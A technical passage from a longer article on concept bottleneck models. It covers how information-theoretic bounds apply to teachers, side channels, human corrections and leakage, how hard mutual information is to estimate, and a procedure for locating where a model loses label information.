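
| Data set | Without teacher | With teacher | Teacher itself |
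|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.3% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Places365 | 33.6% | 35.4% | 47.3% |

The teacher closed about 35% of the gap on ImageNet100 and 13% on Places365. Because the concept scores were already fixed, it could reduce only the label classifier's own error, not the first two parts of the log loss, which come from the input and the concept layer. Within the classifier's error, it could reduce only the part due to imperfect fit. With unlimited data and no sparsity penalty, ordinary training would already find the best linear classifier, so a teacher couldn't improve on it.

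Some of the gain may come from using more concepts. The teacher term increases the weight on fitting the data while the sparsity penalty stays the same, so the label classifier may end up less sparse.

An ablation on ImageNet100 supports this account of what the teacher can do. With a linear encoder, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 90.4%, which closed 72% of the gap to the teacher. A linear layer with thousands of concepts can preserve most of the information in the features, so most of that gap was probably the label classifier's error. The non-linear encoder probably loses more information, which the last step can't recover. These percentages are only a rough guide to the sizes of the three parts, because they measure accuracy rather than log loss.

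A teacher that also shapes the concept layer can reduce the second part as well, because it changes what the scores contain. It can't reduce the first part, which depends only on the data. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains the concept layer to reproduce CLIP's pattern of similarities between images and texts. The resulting model stayed close to CLIP on six of seven data sets. The exception was DTD, a collection of textures on which CLIP itself does poorly.

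In AnyBottle, the teacher helps choose the concepts. Stammer and colleagues compared their full selection method with random selection across their six image data sets. On average, random selection used 231 concepts and fell 2.1 points short of the teacher, while the full method used 145 and fell 0.4 points short.

A poor teacher can make the concept layer worse. In one test, Stammer and colleagues classified sentences from medical abstracts by their role, using a language model's next-word probabilities as the teacher. This teacher averaged 28% accuracy across the classes. AnyBottle selected about 23 concepts and reached 44%, more than the teacher, because its final classifier learns from the true labels. But a linear classifier on all 7,853 active candidate concepts reached 71%, so most of the useful information was available before the selection.

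## When information bypasses the concept scores or a person adds it

The data processing inequality means that a prediction can contain no more information about the correct label than the label classifier's input does. In a strict CBM, that input is only the concept scores, but two common changes can add information to it. Some models have a side channel, a second route by which information from the photograph reaches the label classifier. A person may also replace some of the scores with better values.

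### Three kinds of side channel

A hybrid CBM puts unnamed units beside the concept scores. No annotation constrains these units, so training can fill them with anything that helps to predict the species. If Z stands for their values, then

$$I(Y;\hat Y) \;\le\; I(Y;\hat C,Z) \;=\; I(Y;\hat C) + I(Y;Z\mid\hat C).$$

The last term is the label information that the units add to the scores, and the prediction can exceed the old limit by at most this amount. For two classes, the joint discriminability of ĉ and z likewise replaces KL(ĉ).

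A residual connection leaves the concept layer unchanged. A classifier still turns the concept scores into a total for each species, but another part of the network computes a second set of totals, R, from the image features, and the model adds the two sets together. One number per species is enough for R to contain a complete prediction of its own.

In a concept embedding model (CEM), the network computes two vectors for each concept from the photograph, one for "present" and one for "absent". It then mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability:

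$$e_i = \hat c_i\,e_i^{+} + (1-\hat c_i)\,e_i^{-}.$$

The label classifier takes the mixed vectors as input, but a person sees only the mixing weight ĉ_i for each concept. With 22 concepts and a typical vector size of 16 numbers, the person sees 22 numbers and the label classifier receives 352.

| Design | Chain | Ceiling on I(Y; Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict CBM | Y → X → Ĉ → Ŷ | I(Y; Ĉ) |
| Hybrid | Y → X → (Ĉ, Z) → Ŷ | I(Y; Ĉ, Z) |
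| Residual | Y → X → (Ĉ, R) → Ŷ | I(Y; Ĉ, R) |
| Concept embeddings | Y → X → (e₁, …, e_k) → Ŷ | I(Y; e₁, …, e_k) |

All four ceilings are at most I(Y; X), because the network computes everything from the photograph.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) kept only nine of the 85 concepts in AwA2, a data set of 50 animal species. A linear classifier given the true values of those nine concepts got 76.2% right. No other classifier could do much better from the annotations, because every picture of a species has the same nine values and a linear classifier can already pick the most common species for each pattern. A hard CBM reached 68.2%. Their model, which adds a side channel of 20 unnamed units, reached 91.8%, close to the 92.5% of a black box. At least 15 points of its accuracy must therefore come from information that the nine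 annotations lack.

### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write all these designs as one formula:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z).$$

They then switch the side channel off by replacing p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input. In this "bottleneck mode" the earlier ceiling applies again. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the model gives the same answer with the side channel on and off.

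The score leads to a simple limit. If the two modes agree on a fraction SIS of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most 1 − SIS, so

$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{best accuracy from } \hat C + (1-\mathrm{SIS}).$$

If the score is 90%, the side channel can add at most ten percentage points to what the concept scores support. The score is an estimate from test data. Debot and Marra say a measured score of 60% on 1,000 inputs gives a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%, but the formula they use gives roughly 56% to 64%.

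A low score doesn't mean that the side channel contains information about the label that the concept scores lack. In the earlier XOR example, a linear label classifier could rely on two unnamed units in the side channel, one for "only the first concept is present" and one for "only the second is present". It would then depend heavily on the side channel, although I(Y; Z | Ĉ) would be zero.

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two data sets. In CelebA, the label classifier predicted three facial attributes from the others, which are an incomplete set of concepts. In MNIST-Addition, the concepts are two handwritten digits and the label is their sum, so the set is complete. All the models passed on rounded concept scores. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on MNIST-Addition, where a flexible label classifier doesn't need one.

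They then added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes. On MNIST-Addition, models with a neural network as label classifier became nearly independent of the side channel and stayed accurate, while models with a linear classifier lost either accuracy or independence. On CelebA, the concepts alone aren't enough for full accuracy, so more independence generally meant lower accuracy. The drop could be small, as with the best linear model, which scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of that model's largest weights for "young" were on unnamed units without the penalty, but the largest were on concepts such as grey hair once it was added.

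The comparison probably exaggerates how much the unpenalised models depend on their side channels. Debot and Marra usually switched the channel off in these models by feeding them the average of all the side-channel vectors, which may be unlike anything the label classifier was trained on. The penalised models learned a suitable replacement during training. Some of the unpenalised models' disagreement may therefore come from the unfamiliar input.

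### What a correction adds

An intervention adds information from outside the model. Let V be the list of scores after a person has replaced those in some fixed set S with their annotated values. The label classifier now reads V, so

$$I(Y;\hat Y)\;\le\; I(Y;V)\;\le\; I(Y;\hat C)+I(Y;C_S\mid\hat C).$$

The last term is the person's information about the species beyond what the scores already contain. In the earlier example, where a concept score is flipped at random 10% of the time, a person who fixes every mistake raises the discriminability from 0.502 nats back to 0.832, and the best accuracy from 74% to 80%.

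Corrections can make a model more accurate than its input allows, because the person making them doesn't have to rely on the same picture. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic benchmark in which a model sorts drawings of robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. A known rule determines the type from body parts such as the head, feet and knees. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the concept detector does no better than chance at spotting knees. A CBM with the right seven concepts started at 84.5% accuracy, below the black box's 88%. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised it to 91.8%, and correcting them all raised it to 92.0%.

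Whether a person's corrections help depends on whether the person knows something the scores lack. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model that was also right about 80% of the time overall but did no better than chance on knees. With one correction per robot, the expert raised accuracy to 88.6%, while the language model lowered it slightly, to 83.9%. When the two swapped only their answers about knees, their results swapped as well.

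The label classifier also has to use what the person supplies. Forcing its weight on knees to zero improved accuracy before any corrections, because the detector's guesses no longer hurt it. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, instead of about eight.

A correction can remove information as well as add it, because it overwrites the old score and anything that had leaked into it. In the odd/even test on handwritten digits, the two concepts were absent from every image, yet predicting from their soft scores gave 69% accuracy. Correcting both scores to "absent" would give every image the same scores and reduce accuracy to 50%. Once a person has corrected every concept in a strict CBM, the scores carry at most I(Y; C) of information about the label, however much the encoder's scores contained.

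With a side channel, the ceiling after full correction is I(Y; C, Z) instead. Marcou and colleagues also tested their model on CUB with 22 concepts, where a linear classifier on the true concepts is 84.9% accurate. After full correction, their model's accuracy exceeded 90%.

Most side-channel models leave Z unchanged when a person corrects a concept. Marcou and colleagues instead treat the concept logits and the unnamed logits as jointly normal, with a covariance matrix that the network predicts for each photograph. A correction then shifts the average of the unnamed logits by

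$$\Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(\text{corrected concept logits}-\text{predicted concept logits}),$$

where Σ_rc is the covariance between unnamed and concept logits, and Σ_cc is the covariance among the concept logits. The shift can't add information beyond the photograph and the correction, but it stops the unnamed units from contradicting what the person has just said.

### The case for some leakage

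Most researchers who study leakage want to remove it. They argue that if the stripe score also contains information about the beak, correcting the score may change the prediction in unintended ways. They also argue that leakage makes the explanation unreliable, because a large weight on "striped chest" may reflect something else. A few worry about safety, since leaked information can stop being valid when conditions change. Almudévar and colleagues designed their penalty partly to make corrections work as intended. Each score has a fixed target, so a person correcting it has an obvious value to enter.

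Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the inventors of concept embedding models, replies that real concept sets are usually incomplete. A model that uses only the annotated concepts therefore loses I(Y; X | C), the label information that the concepts miss. Its explanation covers the whole prediction, but the prediction is often wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm, but argues that it can also be "benign", and gives two conditions that define benign leakage.

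Suppose a correction replaces one part of each concept's representation, C̄_i, and leaves the other part, R_i, unchanged. Let R be all the unchanged parts. In a hybrid CBM, C̄_i is the concept score and R is the set of unnamed units.

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Here Ĉ₋ᵢ means the representations of all the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ means their annotated values. Sufficiency means the side channel supplies everything the annotations leave out. Localisation means a concept's contribution to the prediction is in the part a person can change, and the side channel doesn't duplicate it.

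To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the label loss when every concept has its annotated value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[-\ln q(y\mid c,r)\big].$$

The argument for it uses the DPI. For the best possible label classifier, this loss equals

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C).$$

The data fix the first term, so reducing the loss means increasing I(Y; R | C). Because the network computes R from the photograph, this can't exceed I(Y; X | C), and the side channel is sufficient when the two are equal. The proof assumes localisation and a label classifier flexible enough to match the true probabilities. With a linear classifier, training would reward only the information that the classifier can use.

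The new term does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where training inserts its true value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. One experiment that supports this assigned concepts to 22 units of an ordinary network and trained it with the new term but no concept loss. Those units learned to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

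In the main comparison, on CUB with 22 concepts, a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independently trained CBM reached 47.6%. The two predicted the concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. The hybrid also had higher average accuracy across different numbers of corrected concepts.

The label classifiers also looked similar. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights. On average, the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five with the independent CBM, while two independent CBMs from different random starts shared 4.5. Without the new term, the hybrid shared only 2.0.

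The weights are weaker evidence of interpretability than they seem, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. If the hybrid's 22 scores alone support about the same accuracy as the independent CBM's scores do, the limit above implies that the side channel changes at least a quarter of the hybrid's answers. A good response to corrections isn't conclusive evidence either because, as Debot and Marra point out, a model can respond strongly to its concepts and still get much of its information elsewhere.

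The loss term appears necessary when the side channel is large. Espinosa Zarlenga found that corrections hardly improved several leaky models on the 22-concept task unless training included the term. Marcou and colleagues found the same for their model with 500 unnamed units. With only 20 units, the model responded to corrections with or without the term, though better with it.

### A missing concept that the label classifier can't read

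A side channel may contain a missing concept without helping the prediction. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated annotators who had never seen the full range of robots. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, and there are five kinds of each. The training images included only six of these ten kinds, and each of the six had its own concept. For 40% of the test robots, all six foot concepts were therefore correctly marked "absent", so the annotations did not indicate whether the feet were pointy.

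With every concept corrected, a CBM was right on 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the others. A CEM can in principle recover the missing fact from its vectors, so Skirzyński and colleagues trained probes to detect it in four runs of the model. Probes trained on robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy. Probes trained on robots with familiar feet and tested on the unfamiliar ones were between 30% and 90% accurate, and two of the four did worse than guessing.

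The vectors thus contained the information, but in a form that a classifier trained on familiar feet couldn't use reliably. The CEM's own label classifier was also less accurate on robots with unfamiliar feet, at between 71% and 83%, compared with 90% or 91% on the rest. Even with every listed concept corrected, the CEM didn't outperform the black box. Better training on the same images might not help, because nothing in them shows how the network will represent unfamiliar feet.

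### Corrections that make predictions worse

Skirzyński and colleagues also compared concepts from automated methods with concepts that people had chosen or annotated. The table gives the accuracy of CBMs without side channels, before and after correcting the concepts to their true values. Derm7pt is a set of skin-lesion images. The CUB test used 25 species and a single run.

| Data set | Source of the concepts | Before | After |
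|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Robots | A language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Derm7pt | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| CUB | People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

To find the cause, they replaced the robot models' concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. For the language model's concepts, this lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 7.8 points, exactly as much as using the true values did. So accuracy fell because the replacement removed extra information contained in the soft scores.

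These results support the critics on strict CBMs with soft scores. They don't refute the case for benign leakage, which requires the extra information to survive a correction. A CEM trained on the language model's robot concepts kept its accuracy of about 85% after corrections, but the corrections didn't improve it.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to that case in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. The group, which includes both Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a leading critic of leakage, proves that corrections can do unlimited harm even when localisation is exact and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to exact.

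Correcting a concept score can increase the label error, as an example with the kind of label they use shows. Let C be a named concept and U an unnamed fact, both fair coin flips, and let the label be the number C + 10U. The concept score Ĉ is wrong 1% of the time, and the side channel contains only whether U differs from Ĉ. The label classifier can combine the two to work out U perfectly, so its prediction is off by 1 in 1% of cases, an average squared error of 0.01. If a person corrects Ĉ in those cases, the classifier combines the new value with the old side channel, gets U wrong, and is off by 10. The average squared error rises to 1.

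Localisation is exact here, and sufficiency is short by only 0.08 bits. The label classifier's inputs contain 1.92 of the label's 2 bits both before and after the correction, so the information ceiling stays the same. The correction shifts the remaining uncertainty from C, where a mistake matters little, to U, where it matters a lot. Mutual information doesn't reflect this shift because it doesn't measure how much a mistake matters.

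Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label classifier. The theorem is therefore less of a reversal than it may appear. The experiments add more because they include cases where a person corrects only some of the concepts. The loss term covers only the case where every concept is right, which is rare in practice.

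Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB attributes and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the existing term, full correction reduced the loss on average. Yet 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the loss was higher than before any correction. They therefore added a second term, which penalises each single correction that raises the loss:

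$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big].$$

Here ℓ_S is the label loss after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept. This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and left species accuracy at about 78%.

The count of harmful orders overstates the problem because it includes any rise in loss, however small. The largest rise along the way averaged 0.0054 with the first term alone and 0.0004 with both terms. Harm tended to be greater for concept sets that left more of the label unexplained, which are the sets for which a side channel is most useful. Every correction in these tests was right, whereas the simulated expert in the robot study was wrong one time in five. With that expert, the CBM's accuracy was 88.6% after at most one correction per robot but 86.0% after the expert had replaced every concept.

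## Measuring where a trained model loses information

The examples so far used known distributions. For a trained model, we have only a finite set of photographs with scores and labels, and some quantities are much easier to estimate from such a sample than others.

### Log loss gives a lower bound

The label information in the concept scores is easy to bound from below. Train a probe to predict the species from the frozen scores, then measure its log loss on new photographs. No probe can have a true log loss below H(Y | Ĉ), so

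$$I(Y;\hat C) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \text{log loss}.$$

A modest test set is enough to measure log loss well, as McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out. If the probe never gives any label a probability below e^(−F), then with probability 1 − δ the average over N test cases is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true log loss. CUB's test set has 5,794 photographs. For a probe that gives every species a probability of at least 0.01%, the margin is 0.16 nats at 95% confidence. Suppose the measured log loss is 1.20 nats and the 200 species are equally common, so that H(Y) is 5.30 nats. The scores then carry at least 3.9 nats, or 5.7 bits.

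A reliable upper bound is much harder to get, because it requires showing that no classifier could do better. Failing to find a better one doesn't prove this. In the earlier XOR example, a logistic probe does no better than chance on two scores that together determine the label. McAllester and Stratos compare guarantees of this sort to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence". Reliable upper bounds come instead from the design of the layer. If it outputs k hard scores, they carry at most k bits, and if it adds noise of a known size to soft scores, that noise limits how much information they can carry.

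### Large divergences are impossible to certify

Lower bounds are also hard to guarantee when the true value is large. Suppose someone knows the distribution P of the scores for Savannah sparrows exactly, has N examples from the distribution Q for Le Conte's sparrows, and wants a guaranteed lower bound on KL(P‖Q). Replacing a fraction 1/N of Q with cases from P makes the divergence at most ln N, because every list of scores is then at least 1/N times as likely under the new Q as under P. But N examples from the new Q have at least a 25% chance of including none of the added cases, in which case they look exactly like examples from the old Q.

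McAllester and Stratos use this argument to prove a limit on any method that computes lower bounds from N samples. If the bounds are valid 99% of the time for every distribution, the method can report a bound above ln N at most 4% of the time. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, and ln 29 is about 3.4, so nobody can certify a discriminability above about 3.4 nats for a pair of species without further assumptions. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the usual case, in which people have only samples from both distributions.

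The theorem limits lower bounds on mutual information from N samples to 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 22 nats for CUB's test set. Information about 200 species can't exceed 5.3 nats, so the theorem doesn't prevent useful lower bounds on I(Y; Ĉ). The limit does matter for I(X; Ĉ), the information the scores contain about the whole photograph.

McAllester and Stratos tested several methods of estimating mutual information on artificial data where the true value was 106 nats. Six methods based on lower bounds gave between 5 and 62 nats. Estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other gave 104. But each entropy estimate tends to be too high by an unknown amount, so the difference can be wrong in either direction. For randomly paired news articles, which should share almost no information, the subtraction method gave −2.4 bits.

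### When the information is infinite

For an ordinary encoder without randomness, I(X; Ĉ) is usually infinite if the inputs and scores are continuous. We can divide the range of one score into n equally likely intervals. The photograph determines the score and therefore its interval, so I(X; Ĉ) is at least ln n nats, and n can be as large as we like. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves the result this way. According to *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), the result holds for many common activation functions, including the sigmoid that turns logits into probabilities.

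Treating a finite data set as the whole population gives a finite but useless answer. Different inputs almost always get different outputs, so the information equals the entropy of the data set, which is 8.3 nats for 4,096 equally likely inputs, whatever the network has learned. Some researchers had reported that this information falls during training, but they had sorted the outputs into bins. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the binned figure measures how tightly inputs of the same class cluster together.

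Adding random noise to each unit makes the quantity finite and meaningful. In a test by Goldfeld and colleagues on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the number of errors only from 50 to 51. Estimation still took many samples, about four million for one of their networks. The label information is finite even without noise, because it can't exceed H(Y).

### Two ways to score leakage

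Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate leakage as

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid C,\hat C).$$

They compute this from the log losses of two probes, as Almudévar and colleagues did for withheld factors.

Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which some input features determined the concepts and others leaked into the scores. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage, and in nearly every setting it lowered the estimate. Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) were the most reliable probes and random forests the least. In preliminary tests on joint CBMs, estimated leakage also fell as the weight on the concept loss rose. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage can't be. These tests support using the measure to rank models, but they don't show that its values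 are accurate, because Makonnen and colleagues didn't compare the estimates with the true leakage.

Parisini and colleagues take a different approach in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, where they assess one concept at a time. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) score starts from the difference

$$I(Y;\hat C_i) - I(Y;C_i),$$

and their interconcept leakage (ICL) score measures the extra information that a concept score has about other concepts. They estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points. Hard CBMs had leakage scores near zero, and the leakage scores were good predictors of how models respond to interventions. The estimator's bias depends on the number of dimensions, which makes it unsuitable for the vectors of a concept embedding model (CEM).

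The two approaches can disagree completely. CUB's species-wide annotations identify the species almost perfectly, so H(Y | C) is at most about 0.04 bits. Makonnen and colleagues' measure must then be close to zero, however much species information the encoder puts into each score. CTL can still be large, because the "striped chest" annotation carries at most 1 bit about the species, while a real-valued stripe score could identify the species on its own. In other cases, CTL fails. If two scores reveal the label only in combination, as with XOR, CTL can be zero for both.

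Neither CTL nor ICL measures information outside the concept scores. When Skirzyński and colleagues tested four architectures, a model that predicts from the image instead of its concepts scored near zero on both.

### What the CUB audit found

In their October 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues used probe accuracy to find where CBMs get their accuracy on CUB. A small neural network given each photograph's 112 original annotations named the right species 37.5% of the time, and logistic regression and boosted trees did slightly worse. Widely used CBMs exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a "reference band" rather than a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and an image model can use shades of colour or shape that a yes/no annotation leaves out.

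Most CBM papers train and test on species-wide labels rather than each image's annotations, which makes concept accuracy misleading. An encoder could score 100% by recognising the species and outputting its list of concepts, without detecting any of the body parts they describe. An encoder that correctly reported what the annotator saw would score only about 82%, or 84% if only the annotations marked as certain are counted.

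Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes on the outputs of a CEM and a joint CBM to test whether predictions bypass the scores. The CEM's label classifier takes vectors, called "embeddings", as input instead of the scores.

| Model | Training labels | Own accuracy | Soft scores | Rounded scores | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
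| Joint CBM | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM | Species-wide | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Joint CBM | Species-wide | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |

With per-photograph labels, the CEM is 15 points more accurate than the probe on its soft scores, and the embeddings account for the difference. Almudévar and colleagues found a similar pattern on MPI3D, where a CEM's representation removed 43% of the uncertainty about the useful withheld factor, compared with 28% for a soft CBM.

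Rounding lowered the accuracy of the CEM's probe by 13 points with per-photograph labels but barely changed it with species-wide ones. In the species-wide case, the yes/no pattern itself encodes the species. Choosing the species whose official list is closest to the CEM's rounded scores is right 70.5% of the time. Hard scores therefore don't keep species information out of the concept layer if the annotations introduce it.

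Saralajew and colleagues then asked how species information gets into the scores. They trained encoders on the species-wide concept labels and limited how much of the 224-pixel-wide photograph could influence each local feature. Each concept score came from the patch that matched the concept best.

| Patch width | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
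| 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

They conclude that most of the species information in the first encoder's scores comes from outside a local patch. The drop probably overstates this effect, because small patches also hide legitimate evidence such as the shape of a wing, and the patch-based networks may differ from the first one in other ways. Joint training raised probe accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy by 20 points, so the label loss had added species information to the scores while making them less accurate as concept predictions.

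Saralajew and colleagues also note that 43% is close to what the annotations support. But the 43% comes from an encoder trained on species-wide labels, while the 37.5% comes from per-photograph annotations. When they trained the same encoder on per-photograph labels, the probe reached only 25.2%.

A concept's score can also come from the wrong part of the bird. In the 33-pixel encoder trained on species-wide labels, the patch that produced a body concept's score was near the body only 18% of the time. The encoder often used the head, because the head identifies the species well. Training on per-photograph labels raised the figure to 46%. For the CEM, blurring the relevant body part lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, although it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Mutual information can't detect such errors, because it doesn't depend on where in the photograph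 a score comes from.

### Checking the probes against the inequality

Two of the audit's results show that its probes are not optimal. With species-wide labels, the joint CBM's label classifier is right 72.6% of the time using only the model's scores, but the probe on those scores reaches 69.0%. Rounding the 33-pixel encoder's scores also raised probe accuracy from 42.8% to 46.0%. Processing the scores can't add information or raise the best achievable accuracy, so neither result could occur with optimal probes. Both differences are well above the variation between runs.

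In the joint CBM, the model's own label classifier is more accurate than the probe, so the scores support an accuracy of at least 72.6%. Saralajew and colleagues take the 3.6-point difference as a sign of "residual dependence on non-concept pathways", though they add that it may partly reflect how they trained the probe. A strict CBM has no such pathways, so the whole difference must be the probe's error. In the rounding case, a linear probe can't apply a threshold to each score, so rounding made more of the information usable. The soft scores must support an accuracy of at least 46.0%, because a better probe could have rounded them itself.

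Probe accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy the concept scores can support, so subtracting it from the model's own accuracy can exaggerate a bypass. The joint CBM's true bypass is zero, so its measured gap gives a rough idea of the size of this error. That gap is 3.6 points with species-wide labels and 1.0 with per-photograph labels, while the CEM's gaps are 7.2 and 15.3. Probe error could account for half of the CEM's smaller gap, but the larger one is hard to explain that way. Saralajew and colleagues defend their probes by pointing out that a linear probe on the embeddings nearly matches the CEM's own accuracy. This shows that a linear probe can read the embeddings, which training had shaped for the label classifier, but not that a probe can read everything in the scores.

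### A procedure for locating the loss

Log loss makes it possible to divide a model's shortfall against a black box among the concept set, the encoder, the label classifier and any bypass. The procedure needs six log losses, all measured on the same held-out photographs. The numbers here are invented, for a bird model with a side channel:

1. The best available black box, which predicts from the photograph: 0.90 nats.
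2. The best classifier on the per-photograph annotated concepts: 2.40.
3. The best classifier on the concept scores: 1.70.
4. The best classifier on the annotated concepts and the scores together: 1.50.
5. The best classifier on everything the label classifier receives, here the scores and the side channel: 1.10. In a strict CBM, this is the same as step 3.
6. The model itself: 1.25.

The model is 0.35 nats worse than the black box. Subtracting the log losses in pairs shows where the difference comes from.

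| Part | Calculation | Effect on log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Concept set: label information the annotations lack | 2.40 − 0.90 | +1.50 |
| Encoder: label information in the annotations but not in the scores | 1.70 − 1.50 | +0.20 |
| Encoder: leakage into the scores | 1.50 − 2.40 | −0.90 |
| Bypass: label information the side channel adds | 1.10 − 1.70 | −0.60 |
| Label classifier: its own error | 1.25 − 1.10 | +0.15 |
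| Total | | +0.35 |

The total is small even though the concept set is poor. A model that used only the information in the annotations would be at least 1.50 nats worse than the black box, but leakage and the side channel offset all of that. Retraining the label classifier could recover 0.15 nats, because another classifier has already done so with the same inputs. The leakage isn't necessarily a fault, since Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful when the concept set is incomplete.

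The data processing inequality gives a rule for choosing the best classifier at each step, which is to count any classifier on a processed version of an input as a classifier on the input itself. Step 3 should therefore include probes that round the scores first, and step 5 should include the model's own label classifier. Applying this rule to the audit replaces 69.0% with 72.6% for the joint CBM and removes its apparent bypass. The rule also applies to step 1, where a CBM that beats the black box becomes the best known classifier on the photograph and shows that the black box was too weak to serve as a reference. Choosing the classifiers on validation data avoids favouring one that was only lucky on the test set.

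The audit covers most of the steps for the CEM with per-photograph labels, but it reports accuracies and doesn't include a black box. The CEM's accuracy is 30 points above the 37.5% obtained from the annotations. The soft scores add 14.7 points and the embeddings add 16.4, and the label classifier then loses about 1. A better probe on the scores would attribute more of the gain to the scores and less to the embeddings.

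Species-wide labels would invalidate the procedure. They identify the species almost perfectly, so step 2 would give a log loss near zero, and the concept set would appear to contain more information about the species than the photograph does.

A high log loss at step 2 can also be hard to interpret, because either an incomplete concept set or an unsuitable classifier can cause it. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several kinds of classifier on the true concepts. If a flexible classifier does much better than a linear one, the concepts were informative and the linear classifier was unsuitable. If all of them do badly, the concept set is the more likely cause, though an untried classifier might still succeed.

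Synthetic data can show where a model loses information because the rule that produces the label is known. In a benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues, a model checks photographs of completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column and block is correct. A board is valid exactly when all 27 are correct, so the concept set is complete and the ideal label classifier is an AND. With that classifier in place, any remaining error must come from the encoder. If the encoder gets each concept wrong only 1% of the time, independently, the model will still reject about 24% of valid boards.
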